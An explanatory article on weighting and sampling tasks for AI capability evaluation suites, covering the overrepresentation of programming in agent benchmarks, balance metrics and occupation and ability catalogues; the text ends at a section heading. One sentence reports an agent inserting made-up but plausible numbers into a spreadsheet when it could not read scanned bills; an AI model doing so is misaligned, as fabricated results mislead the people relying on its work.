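# Building balanced capability evaluation suites for AI systems by weighted sampling of tasks

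## What is a balanced evaluation suite?

A capability evaluation suite is a set of tasks that evaluators give to an AI system to judge what it can do. Developers publish the results when they release a model, and *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues) notes that some government testing programmes and laws also rely on such tests. The headline result is usually the share of tasks the system solved, which depends as much on the choice of tasks as on the system. People who assemble suites tend to choose tasks that are easy to collect and that a computer can mark, mainly programming and mathematics problems (the next section gives the evidence).

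The builders of a balanced suite start with a structured list of the work or abilities they care about. They decide how much weight each part should get, and then draw tasks to match those weights.

### The terms

A task is a piece of work with instructions and a way of scoring the result, such as a request to answer a tenant who disputes a deduction from a deposit, with a marking sheet for the answer. A benchmark is a published collection of tasks with a fixed scoring method that researchers use to compare systems. One well-known benchmark is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from abstract algebra to professional law. A suite is the whole set of tasks used to judge a system. It may combine several benchmarks, for example MMLU with a few hundred programming problems and some contract-drafting exercises.

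Terms for the parts of an evaluation vary. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls a single question a "test item" and a set of evaluations a "testing run". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, uses "task" for the whole activity and "item" for each question in it.

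A catalogue, which statisticians call a sampling frame, is the structured list from which builders draw their tasks. Some catalogues list work, by occupation and duty; others list abilities. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo et al., 2026) presents a catalogue of abilities with 14 top-level branches, such as memory, reasoning and moral reasoning, and 91 subskills beneath them. Each top-level branch is a domain, as legal work would be in a catalogue of occupations. A stratum is a group of entries from which builders draw a fixed number of tasks. For example, they might draw twenty tasks from hard legal work and twenty from easy legal work. An importance weight is the share of the total that builders intend a domain or stratum to have, and they set it before seeing any results. If law has a weight of 25%, legal tasks should account for a quarter of the result.

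Coverage is the share of catalogue entries or branches that at least one task tests. It depends on which level of the catalogue one counts. A suite with one subskill from each of the 14 domains in Fang and colleagues' catalogue would cover every domain but only 15% of the subskills. Psychologists have a related idea, content validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) explains as whether an evaluation covers the full scope of what it should measure "or only an easily measurable subset".

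A suite is balanced when each domain's influence on the result matches its importance weight. This is a stricter requirement than coverage. A suite with a thousand programming tasks and one task from every other domain would cover every domain but be far from balanced. A suite that gave law and software equal influence would also be unbalanced if law deserved 25% and software 10%.

### Every score is an average over some distribution

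Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, wrote down the general form. Let M be the set of tasks, R(μ) the system's result on task μ, and p(μ) the probability, or weight, of that task. Average performance is then

Φ = Σ p(μ) × E[R(μ)],

where the sum runs over all tasks in M and E stands for the expected result, since a system may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The smallest case has two tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, imagine an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another. If the first task makes up three quarters of the population, the agent's success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. With the shares swapped it would be 0.65, although nothing about the agent has changed.

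Every evaluation suite uses some p. Evaluators who count correct answers set p to one divided by the number of tasks, so each domain is weighted by how many tasks somebody happened to collect for it. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) notes that the distribution can follow how often tasks occur in nature or deliberately emphasize the important ones. Often it does neither. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed took their items only from readily accessible datasets and another 27.0% did so in part, while 17.1% used at least some random sampling from a defined space of tasks. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict performance on large numbers.

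The size of the effect is easiest to see in an invented case with four domains.

| Domain | Share of easily collected tasks | Importance weight | Model's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 70% | 10% | 90% |
| Management | 15% | 50% | 50% |
| Science | 10% | 15% | 60% |
| Law | 5% | 25% | 40% |

A plain average over the easily collected tasks gives 63 + 7.5 + 6 + 2 = 78.5%, with software alone contributing 63 points. Weighting by importance gives 9 + 25 + 9 + 10 = 53%.

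The 25.5-point gap arises because the mix of tasks is far from the intended one and the model's success rate varies across domains. A model that succeeded on 60% of tasks in every domain would score 60% under any weights. This model does best in the domains where tasks are easiest to collect, so the convenience average overstates its performance. The choice of weights can also change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose a rival succeeds on 80% of the tasks in software, 60% in management, 65% in science and 55% in law. It scores lower than the first model on the convenience average (about 74% against 78.5%) but higher on the weighted average (61.5% against 53%).

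One can also measure how far apart the two mixes are. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) does this for task difficulty. It sets a target distribution, computes how far the benchmark's distribution is from it, and proves that this distance limits how much the benchmark can distort the difference between two models. Domains have no natural order, so for them it is enough to count the tasks that would have to move to another domain for the shares to match the weights. In the example, that is 60 of every 100 tasks. Since the model's best and worst domains are 50 points apart, a mismatch of that size could shift its score by at most 0.60 × 50 = 30 points, and the actual shift is close to that.

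Ten times as many tasks in the same proportions would make the figure of 78.5% more precise (a later section works out the standard errors), but would not fix the task mix. Repeated attempts at each task would also make the figure more precise, but Milletarì and Kundu note that they "cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix". In its *New Report* of February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often conflate: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The distinction matters for the error bars, but it does not solve the problem of the mix, because the universe of questions similar to the convenience suite is also 70% software.

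### Three places where weight enters

An importance weight of 50% for management is the influence the builders intend it to have. Its effective weight, the influence it actually has, depends on how many management tasks they draw, how much each task counts in the score, and how much models' scores differ on those tasks.

The number of tasks in a domain determines its weight in the total score only when every task counts equally. Large domains then dominate. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, counted 91 college physics questions and 1,534 professional law questions in MMLU. In a raw total, law therefore counts about 17 times as much as physics, and it seems unlikely that anyone would choose that ratio deliberately.

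Builders can decide how many tasks to draw from each group separately from how much that group counts toward the total score. Hernández-Orallo describes a collection of exercises in five clusters of 60, 20, 70, 110 and 30. The evaluator draws ten from each cluster, so that even the smallest is properly tested, and then multiplies each cluster's result by the cluster's size. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in production work, instead averages scores within each of six domains and gives the domains equal weight, so one of its 11 human-resources tasks counts about twice as much as one of its 23 procurement tasks. The builders of the four-domain suite could also correct its balance by reweighting the tasks they have, but each law task would then count 35 times as much as each software task, and a few odd law tasks could swing the total score.

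Choosing task weights means choosing a distribution of tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) shows this with 228 software tasks in 79 families of related tasks. The tasks come from METR, a research non-profit that compares AI systems with the time people need for the same work. The results describe a randomly picked task if every task has equal weight, or a randomly picked family if every family does. METR uses a compromise between the two, based on the square root of family size.

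The scoring formula can also shift weight between scores without anyone intending it. A harmonic mean averages the reciprocals of the scores, so very low scores have a large effect on the result. *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark for small models that handle images and text, uses a harmonic mean to combine seven scores, each with a stated weight of one seventh, or 0.14. Averaged over 42 models, two of the seven had effective weights of 0.29 and 0.26. The effect is much stronger in a 498-task benchmark for making code run faster, which *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines. The ten worst tasks in that benchmark carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the score weight, depending on the submission. A benchmark may have good reason to penalize near-total failures heavily, but readers will probably assume that the score summarizes all 498 tasks.

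Separation between models is the least visible of the three. *Ratings and rankings* (2011), a study of composite indicators, describes a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, with a weight of one third each. If the three scores are uncorrelated and publications have a variance of 7 while the other two have a variance of 1, publications account for seven ninths of the variation in the final rating, despite their weight of one third. The same can happen with the four domains. Suppose that success rates in a group of models range from 48 to 52% on management tasks and from 20 to 80% on legal tasks. Management, with half the weight, can then change a model's total by at most 2 points, while law, with a quarter of the weight, can change it by up to 15.

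Item response theory, the statistics behind many school and university exams, has a parameter called discrimination for how well a task separates strong models from weak ones. In the version that Xie and colleagues use, the probability that a model of ability θ solves a task is 1 / (1 + e^−(aθ + d)), where d is the easiness of the task and a is its discrimination. When a is near zero, strong and weak models succeed almost equally often, so the task doesn't help rank them. Hernández-Orallo explains that a task can also separate models sharply around one level of ability and hardly at all above or below it. Tasks that separated last year's leading models may therefore be useless for ranking this year's.

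Whether weak separation between models needs a remedy depends on what the suite is meant to measure. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) holds that a benchmark on which every model scores above 90% carries no information about relative capability, and gives more weight to benchmarks that still separate the best models. This is sensible for ranking models, but it would be a mistake when estimating how much of the work a model can do, because that estimate should include the tasks all models do well.

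### Balance for what purpose?

According to the International Network's guide, the purpose of an evaluation "shapes every decision that follows". That includes the choice of weights, and no single distribution suits every purpose.

Forecasting economic effects requires a task distribution that resembles work, with domains weighted by something like hours, wages or employment. The importance weights in the example are of this kind. It also matters whose experience the average describes. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares an AI system to a bridge whose spans alternate between a safe 2 metres and a dangerous 8. An engineer who averages over spans gets 5 metres. A person walking across covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so their average is 6.8 metres. Both averages are correct, but only the walker's describes the risk of using the bridge.

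Describing general ability requires a catalogue of abilities. Giving each domain in the catalogue an equal share would give the model in the example 60%. Equal shares are only partly neutral, because the result depends on how the catalogue divides abilities into domains. If its compilers split software into two domains, with the model at 90% in both, equal shares would give 66%. A suite can also test isolated abilities or whole tasks. Elliott, in *Building an assessment of artificial intelligence capabilities*, written for the OECD's project on AI and skills, argues for both, because tests of single abilities can locate a weakness, while whole tasks show whether the abilities work together.

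An average over ordinary work is almost useless for warning of danger. If one task in a thousand tested whether a system could copy itself to other computers, a jump from certain failure to certain success would raise the average by only 0.1 percentage points. A warning depends on whether the system can do the dangerous task at all. This is closer to the best-case performance that Hernández-Orallo lists beside the average, which is the highest result on any task in the set. How often a task comes up in ordinary use also doesn't show whether it belongs in that set. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis of 194,955 public benchmark questions, none of which concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A suite made from those questions could not warn of these capabilities, however they were weighted. Dangerous capabilities need their own sampling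 rules, which a later section describes.

### The order of work

The work goes in six steps.

1. State the purpose: the decision or forecast that the result should inform, and the population of tasks it should speak for.
2. Choose a catalogue that fits the purpose, and write down what it leaves out.
3. Set the importance weights and give the reasons for them.
4. Draw the tasks, with enough in each stratum to say something about it. The International Network warns that automatic marking creates a pull towards whatever a machine can score, so builders should record each entry they skip because it is hard to mark.
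5. Check the result: the coverage, the distance between the actual and the intended mix, and the effective weight of each domain once real models have taken the test.
6. Report the weights with the total, and beside the total a profile, meaning the separate scores by domain. In the example the profile is 90, 50, 60 and 40, and a reader who disagrees with the weights can apply others.

Evaluators who assemble a suite from existing benchmarks often sample tasks before deciding what the suite is for. The International Network's guide and the benchmark life cycle of Reuel and colleagues both start with the purpose. It is just as important to fix the weights before seeing the results. An evaluator who chose them afterwards could report any score from 40% to 90% for the model in the example, and each would be a correctly computed weighted average. The International Network recommends preregistration,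 in which evaluators agree on objectives and approach before they collect any data. The preregistration should include the weights.

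## How lopsided are existing benchmarks?

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) is the broadest comparison of benchmark tasks with real work. It compares 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labour market. An agent is a system that works in steps inside an environment, such as a web browser, and receives the result of each action before taking the next. The comparison excludes single-question benchmarks such as MMLU.

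### Mapping tasks to occupations

Wang and colleagues built two classifications from O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. The first covers domains, with 23 job families, such as management and legal work, divided into 743 occupations and 5,806 work tasks that involve a computer. The second covers work activities, which they call skills. It has four broad categories (information input, mental processes, interacting with others, and work output), which divide into 9 and then 41 activities, such as "Getting Information". They took each occupation's employment and median pay from official statistics. To estimate how much employment an activity represents, they multiplied the number of workers in each occupation by O\*NET's rating of how important the activity is to that occupation.

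The language model GPT-5 mapped each benchmark task to the classification. It received the task's instructions along with the whole classification, and returned every entry it labeled relevant. About three quarters of the tasks matched more than one domain. To save money, the researchers drew tasks from each benchmark in batches of five and stopped when further batches added almost nothing to coverage, which left 10,288 tasks.

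The results describe a sample whose mix of tasks differs from that of the full benchmarks. WorkArena, WebShop and ColBench hold 68% of the 72,342 tasks but only 14% of the sample, because the researchers took 300 tasks from most of the large benchmarks. A suite of all 72,342 tasks would consist largely of office software, online shopping and programming exercises.

### Where the tasks are

*Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the number of benchmark examples in three job families, along with the study's employment and pay figures. The last column is the number of examples divided by the number of workers.

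| Job family | Benchmark examples | Workers (millions) | Total pay ($ billion a year) | Examples per million workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 8,622 | 5.2 | 564 | 1,658 |
| Office and administrative support | 3,186 | 18.2 | 870 | 175 |
| Management | 676 | 11.0 | 1,326 | 61 |

Computer and mathematical work, which in these benchmarks is mainly programming, has 27 times as many examples per worker as management and 30 times as many per dollar of pay. Managers do most of their work on computers, so a lack of digital tasks can't explain the gap. When Wang and colleagues had a language model classify each occupation's duties as digital or physical, it labeled 88% of management work digital, along with 70% of legal work and 71% of architecture and engineering work. Yet they report that management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples, law for 0.3%, and architecture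 and engineering for 0.7%.

These are shares of 19,179 examples, more than the 10,288 tasks in the sample, presumably because a task that matches two domains counts once in each. Of these examples, 45% are in computer and mathematical work and 17% are in office support. But management's 676 examples would be 3.5% of the total, not 1.4% as published, so the figures for the small domains are uncertain by a factor of two or more.

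The employment figure also needs correcting. Wang and colleagues put computer and mathematical occupations at 7.6% of US employment. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2025), these occupations had 5.19 million of the country's 154.2 million workers in May 2024, or 3.4%. The share was the same in May 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The study's own chart also uses 5.2 million workers, which is 7.6% of about 68 million, so the researchers may have divided by digital employment only. Computer and mathematical work's share of the benchmarks is about 13 times its share of employment using the official total, and about six times using the study's figure.

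Management accounts for 7.1% of employment and, based on the Bureau's average wages, about 15% of all pay. Both versions of its benchmark share are well below these figures. Office support is overrepresented relative to employment, with 17% of the examples but about 12% of jobs, so the imbalance is not simply between programming and everything else.

Benchmarks are just as uneven across work activities. "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers" dominate, although they represent 3.1% and 2.4% of employment by importance. The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* cites the study's chart, which shows 6,840 examples of working with computers and none of guiding subordinates or developing teams.

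Domains with few tasks also tend to have simpler ones. Wang and colleagues measured a task's complexity by the number of separate steps in an agent's attempt at it. Outside computing, business and office work, they found few tasks with more than six steps. Anyone who wants to draw hard tasks from every domain may therefore find hardly any in existing benchmarks for some domains.

### How reliable are the labels?

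GPT-5 found a valid domain for 91.2% of the tasks and a valid activity for 95.5%. The other tasks dropped out of the counts, which would distort the shares if they came mostly from a few domains. Wang and colleagues compared the labels with the judgement of two annotators on 90 randomly chosen tasks and report 90.9% agreement on domains and 89.3% on activities. In a larger check described in their appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with the model on 92% of domains and 93% of activities. The students graded labels that the model had already chosen, so people who label tasks from scratch would probably agree with it less often.

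An error rate of around 10% could not explain the dominance of computer work, but it could easily explain much of what the study found about law. Law's 0.3% share is about 58 of the 19,179 examples. If the model had wrongly labeled only 0.15% of the other examples as legal, half of those 58 would have nothing to do with law. A random check of 90 tasks might not include a single legal one, so the overall agreement rate is almost no evidence about errors in such a small domain. Builders who depend on automatic labels should have people check a fixed number of tasks in every domain.

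Many of the disagreements came from vague instructions. The task "build a music recommendation system" could belong to media, because of its subject, or to computing, because it requires writing a program. The choice between subject and method can change the category of many tasks, since an agent may write a program for almost any job. Similar activities also cause disagreements. *The O\*NET Work-Activity Taxonomy for Knowledge Work Agents* lists pairs that are easy to confuse, such as analysis, which means interpreting evidence, and investigation, which means reconstructing an event. Confusing two activities in the same broad category changes the fine-grained shares but not the broad ones, so the broad shares are more trustworthy.

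### Why programming dominates

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance mainly to convenience. Programming tasks are easy to specify, and a computer can check the answers by running tests. Management and legal tasks often have ambiguous goals, and it may take a long time to find out whether a decision was right. The researchers inferred this explanation from the pattern of tasks, not by asking benchmark builders, but it fits the finding by Bean and colleagues that many builders use whatever datasets are easily accessible.

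Ease of marking also affects which kinds of benchmark exist for a domain. Law is rare in agent benchmarks, but MMLU has more than 1,500 law questions, which a computer can mark by comparing the chosen letter with the correct one. Wang and colleagues note that many domains with few agent tasks are well covered by older benchmarks of this simpler kind. The shortage is mostly in long tasks that require a system to produce legal or managerial work.

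Management work can be marked automatically if builders write a checklist for each task, but this takes more effort than marking programming tasks and leaves more room for dispute. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) used 615 questions from 238 business-school cases in 18 disciplines. They turned the instructors' model answers into checklists, and a language model marked each answer against its list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% with credit for each item, but it satisfied the whole checklist on only 49.6% of questions. GPT-5.4 scored 87.2% and 47.6% under the same two rules. A programming task usually has one set of tests that the program passes or fails, while here the builders had to choose between two reasonable rules whose results differ by almost 40 points.

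Demand may be another cause of the imbalance. The Decoder cites an Anthropic analysis in which software development accounted for nearly half of agents' actions through the company's public interface. Developers have good reason to test what their customers use. A 45% share of computer work would be about right for a suite meant to represent current use of agents, but badly unbalanced for a forecast about the whole economy. Current use is a questionable target, though, because people use agents for work that agents already do well, which depends partly on what developers have trained and tested them to do.

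### Does programming skill carry over?

One could object that the imbalance does little harm because programming is useful almost everywhere. An agent that can program can also clean a spreadsheet or search a thousand contracts. Wang and colleagues accept that better software skills could speed up many other kinds of work.

There is good evidence that agents use programming for almost all their work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao et al., 2025) compared 48 human workers with four agent set-ups on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents wrote programs in 93.8% of cases, even to design a logo or make slides. Workers need programming skills in 82.5% of the computer-using occupations in the study, of which only 12.2% are engineering occupations. But the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% below the human workers', and the agents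 had particular trouble with steps that are hard to program. One agent couldn't read the amounts on scanned bills, so it put made-up but plausible numbers in a spreadsheet. The agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would do better. Still, the experiment shows that a system can use programming for almost everything without being equally good at everything.

Training experiments offer a more direct test. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on 363 long office tasks that involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, but no software engineering. Its success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming tasks, rose by 5.8 percentage points. The researchers compared its attempts before and after training and found that it had become better at choosing intermediate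 goals, keeping track of information, sticking to the original requirements and checking results. They think these habits explain the improvement, though they did not isolate the cause.

The result supports the idea that office work and programming share some abilities. It is weaker support for the objection, because the transfer ran from office work to programming, and the objection depends on transfer from programming to office work. Even that transfer would not be enough. If training in one domain raised success in another from 20% to 26%, a score of 80% in the first would still greatly overestimate success in the second. A programming-heavy suite would give the right total only if success rates were similar across domains, or if evaluators knew how to convert one rate into another.

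METR's measurements suggest that AI systems' abilities differ across domains. METR estimates a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes similar exponential growth in several domains but different time horizons in each. METR expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and cautions that its own tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Programming results may therefore be a reasonable guide to the speed of progress in other domains but a poor guide to the time horizons there.

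Freelance work offers similar but weaker evidence. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on paid digital projects from freelance platforms. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard in late 2025, and that the figure was still below 5% in mid-2026, when agents were already speeding up software engineering. The low score is partly due to the difficulty of completing whole projects to a strict standard, and newer models may score higher.

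Programming tasks therefore deserve some weight beyond the software industry's share, since they test an ability that agents use in many jobs, but they can't replace tasks from those jobs. A later section examines whether tasks with different labels measure different things.

### Measuring balance

Builders need a few numbers to describe how a set of tasks is spread. Let q<sub>i</sub> be the share of tasks in domain i, w<sub>i</sub> its importance weight, and k the number of domains. Besides coverage, builders can compute evenness, which is the entropy of the task shares divided by its maximum:

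evenness = −Σ q<sub>i</sub> ln q<sub>i</sub> / ln k.

It is 0 when all tasks are in one domain and 1 when every domain has the same number. Neither measure involves the weights, so neither can establish that a suite is balanced. That takes a distance from the target distribution. Total variation distance is

½ Σ |q<sub>i</sub> − w<sub>i</sub>|,

which is the share of tasks that would have to move to another domain, as calculated in the previous section. Another option is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target relative to the pool,

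Σ w<sub>i</sub> ln(w<sub>i</sub> / q<sub>i</sub>),

measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. It grows quickly when an important domain has very few tasks and is infinite when such a domain has none. The order matters: with the pool and the target swapped, the result is generally different.

The table applies these measures to the four-domain example. The convenience pool is the example's set of easily collected tasks, and the last row shows the importance weights.

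| Task shares (software / management / science / law) | Coverage | Evenness | Total variation distance | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience pool: 70 / 15 / 10 / 5 | 100% | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Same shares, rearranged: 5 / 70 / 10 / 15 | 100% | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Equal shares: 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| No law: 10 / 65 / 25 / 0 | 75% | 0.62 | 0.25 | infinite |
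| Target: 10 / 50 / 15 / 25 | 100% | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

The convenience pool covers every domain, yet it is further from the target than the suite with no legal tasks. Rearranging the pool's shares leaves evenness at 0.66 but cuts the distance by two thirds, because management now has the most tasks. Equal shares give perfect evenness, but a quarter of the tasks would still have to move to other domains to match the target. Total variation distance is 0.25 for both equal shares and the suite without law, although reweighting can't add the missing legal tasks. Only the infinite divergence and the lower coverage show that a domain is missing. It makes sense to report coverage together with at least one distance from the target.

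All four measures describe numbers of tasks, so none of them can reveal a domain's effective weight.

Wang and colleagues report that their 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5% of the domain classification and 85.4% of the activity classification. Judging by the results in their appendix and main table, these percentages appear to count broad categories. The domain figure for every benchmark is a multiple of 1/23, and 56.5% is 13 of the 23 job families, while 85.4% is 35 of the 41 activities. This doesn't match the paper's definition of coverage, which is the share of paths from the top of a classification to its most detailed entries, of which there are several thousand. Coverage of individual occupations or work tasks is probably much lower.

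A large benchmark can cover very few job families. SWE-bench has 2,294 programming tasks and covers 3 of the 23 families, while GDPval, a set of 220 professional tasks described in a later section, covers 11. Activity coverage is higher overall because one task usually involves several activities. For example, booking a business trip might involve looking up information, comparing options and writing to a colleague, and each would count as covered.

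Coverage can therefore be 85.4% even when a single activity has 6,840 examples. Adding tasks can never lower coverage, even if every new task makes the balance worse, whereas the distance measures do respond to imbalance. Total variation distance is at least as large as the gap between the two distributions in any one family. Computer and mathematical work has 45% of the examples but 3.4% of employment, so the benchmarks' distance from the employment distribution is at least 0.42, whatever the shares of the other 22 families.

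### Evenness before and after selection

Builders seldom publish such figures for the pool they started from. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) did so in *OCTAVE* for a benchmark in which agents build complete browser games. They divided game development into eight capabilities, including core rules, the behaviour of computer-controlled characters, player controls, and feedback such as sounds and visual effects. They labelled 250 candidate tasks based on players' requests, had experts review the labels, and then chose 150 tasks, mainly to balance the capabilities.

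They measured evenness with Jain's index, which engineers originally used to judge whether a network shares its capacity fairly. If c<sub>i</sub> is the number of tasks that involve capability i, the index is

J = (Σ c<sub>i</sub>)² / (8 Σ c<sub>i</sub>²).

Jain's index ranges from 1/8, when all labels belong to one capability, to 1, when all eight capabilities are equally common. Selection raised it from 0.8482 to 0.8696. Entropy divided by its maximum rose from 0.955 to 0.961, so the improvement is small on either scale. Values from the two indices are not comparable. For example, the four-domain convenience pool has an evenness of 0.66 by entropy but 0.48 by Jain's index.

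Coverage was 100% before and after, so it would have shown no change. The index also doesn't show that feedback, already the rarest capability, fell from 22.4% of the tasks to 20.7%, while guidance and menus rose from 40.4% to 53.3%. Feedback was also one of the two capabilities on which the tested systems did worst. Part of the remaining unevenness was unavoidable, because every game needs core rules and a task can carry several labels. But 56 of the 250 candidates involved feedback, and Li and colleagues kept only 31 of them, although the selection had room for all 56. They then added 30 tasks from other sources without selecting them for balance, and the index fell back to 0.8573 for the final 180 tasks.

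## What list of tasks or abilities should be sampled from?

Li and colleagues could balance their game benchmark only across the eight capabilities they had listed. Jain's index would have been the same even if they had left out a ninth, such as multiplayer interaction. All the measures in the previous section have this limit, because they compare tasks with a list but don't measure whether the list is complete. Builders can choose from four main kinds of list.

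| Kind of catalogue | What an entry is | Who makes it | What it leaves out | How an entry becomes a runnable task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | A duty in a job | A government, from surveys of workers and experts | Unpaid activity, new kinds of work, most dangerous uses | Someone who knows the work writes a case and a marking sheet |
| Human abilities | A mental ability, such as planning | Researchers, from psychology and neuroscience | Abilities that only machines have | A test designer writes an exercise that isolates the ability |
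| Demand scales | A level of difficulty on one dimension | Researchers in AI and psychology | So far, images, robotics and long work with tools | Builders label existing tasks and pick those at the level they need |
| Generated lists | A narrow skill within a subject | A language model | Skills the model fails to propose | The model writes the tasks too |

### Lists of occupations

The US Department of Labor launched O\*NET in 1998 for purposes such as career guidance and helping unemployed people back into work, according to *A database for a changing economy*, a review of the system. O\*NET covers nearly 1,000 occupations. Most of its data come from questionnaires sent to people who do each job and to experts on it.

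Some parts of O\*NET apply to every occupation, including the work activities that Wang and colleagues used, such as "Getting Information". Other parts, according to O\*NET's content model, are specific to one occupation. The most useful of these for suite builders are the task statements, which each describe a duty in one sentence. For example, one duty of lawyers is drafting documents such as wills, leases and contracts.

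O\*NET's *Task Ratings* gives the relevance, importance and frequency of these duties for 911 occupations. Relevance is the percentage of workers who say the duty is part of their job. Importance runs from 1 to 5, and frequency from once a year or less to hourly or more. Each rating has a 95% confidence interval, and O\*NET flags imprecise ratings. A duty can be important but rare. For example, an airline pilot may go a year without an engine failure, but handling one is among the job's most important duties. Sampling by frequency would almost never select this duty, while sampling by importance would select it about as often as a routine landing.

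A task statement needs a lot of added detail before an AI system can be tested on it. To use the lawyers' entry, someone who knows the work has to invent a client, decide what the lease should achieve, supply the earlier correspondence and write a marking sheet. The lease could be a standard one for a flat or one for a shopping centre with forty tenants. O\*NET does not rate the difficulty of individual duties, so the builder has to choose how hard to make the task, and this choice could easily affect the score more than the choice of entry.

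A list of paid jobs also leaves out much of what people do with AI, such as getting help with a family budget or a parent's medical appointments. It misses new kinds of work because only people already doing a job can fill in a questionnaire about it. Hernández-Orallo, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD, expects AI to make new work appear faster by creating duties such as monitoring AI systems and preparing their training data. Most dangerous uses, such as extortion, are also missing because they are not occupations. Suites for dangerous capabilities often start from catalogues of threat pathways instead, which a later section covers.

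*The O\*NET content model*, a critical review, calls O\*NET's scope and sampling impressive but finds gaps, duplicated content and vague wording. The duplication matters for sampling because a duty listed under two descriptions is twice as likely to be selected.

Lists from outside the US divide work differently. Hernández-Orallo compares O\*NET's 23 groups, which mostly follow economic sectors, with the ten groups of the international classification ISCO, such as managers, professionals and clerical support workers. ESCO, the European system, has about 3,000 occupations and 13,500 skills. He points out that the skills in all such lists depend on a particular economy at a particular time.

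### Lists of human abilities

Some researchers prefer to start from abilities, which change more slowly than jobs. In the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten cognitive faculties they think an artificial general intelligence would need. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions, which include planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. They divide most faculties further. Memory, for instance, consists of world knowledge, memory for events, memory for skills, remembering to do something later, and forgetting outdated information.

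Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol with three stages:

1. Evaluators give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate particular abilities and vary in format and difficulty. They should also stay private, so that no system can have seen them in training, and a third party should audit them.
2. Evaluators give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
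3. Evaluators work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each faculty, which produces a profile of ten percentiles.

Percentiles are easy to understand, but they depend heavily on who is in the sample. On questions of medical knowledge, a current model would probably outperform nearly everyone in a sample of ordinary adults, but a smaller share of doctors. Percentiles also can't show any further progress once the system outperforms everyone in the sample.

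Psychologists have spent decades working out how to test human abilities. A list of these abilities also doesn't come from existing benchmarks, so evaluators can use it to find what those benchmarks leave out or barely cover. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Google's announcement of the framework, Burnell and Kelly (2026) name learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the faculties with the largest gaps in evaluation. Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these five. Fang and colleagues found similar gaps when they mapped 15,934 research papers on language models to their own catalogue of abilities. Six of their 14 domains each appeared in fewer than 2% of the papers. Research within domains was also narrow, with 97.9% of the papers in the median domain involving the same subskill.

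The main objection is that human categories may not fit machines. Hernández-Orallo explains that a list derived from human populations can group different things under one ability because they happen to go together in our species, or separate similar things because different parts of the brain handle them. For example, people who can write a good essay can usually spell the words in it, so testing one skill is a fair guide to the other. But Burnell and colleagues note that AI systems have had trouble with spelling, because they receive text in an encoded form that loses some of the detail.

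Burnell and colleagues accept much of this. They expect some aspects of human cognition to be irrelevant to machines, and note that some AI systems already have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving their surroundings by lidar (laser ranging). They also dropped the usual distinction between short-term and long-term memory because it describes mechanisms of the human brain. Tools add a difficulty because they can change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search.

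The objection matters more for interpreting scores than for using the list to check coverage. A builder who works through the ten faculties will notice that a suite has no tests of planning, whether or not planning is a single ability in machines. But an AI system that scores well on a few attention tasks may not score well on others, whereas people tend to. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to performance in real work. Neither the list nor the protocol assigns weights to the faculties. The 2025 proposal "A Definition of AGI", discussed in the next section, weights its ten domains equally.

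### Scales of what a task demands

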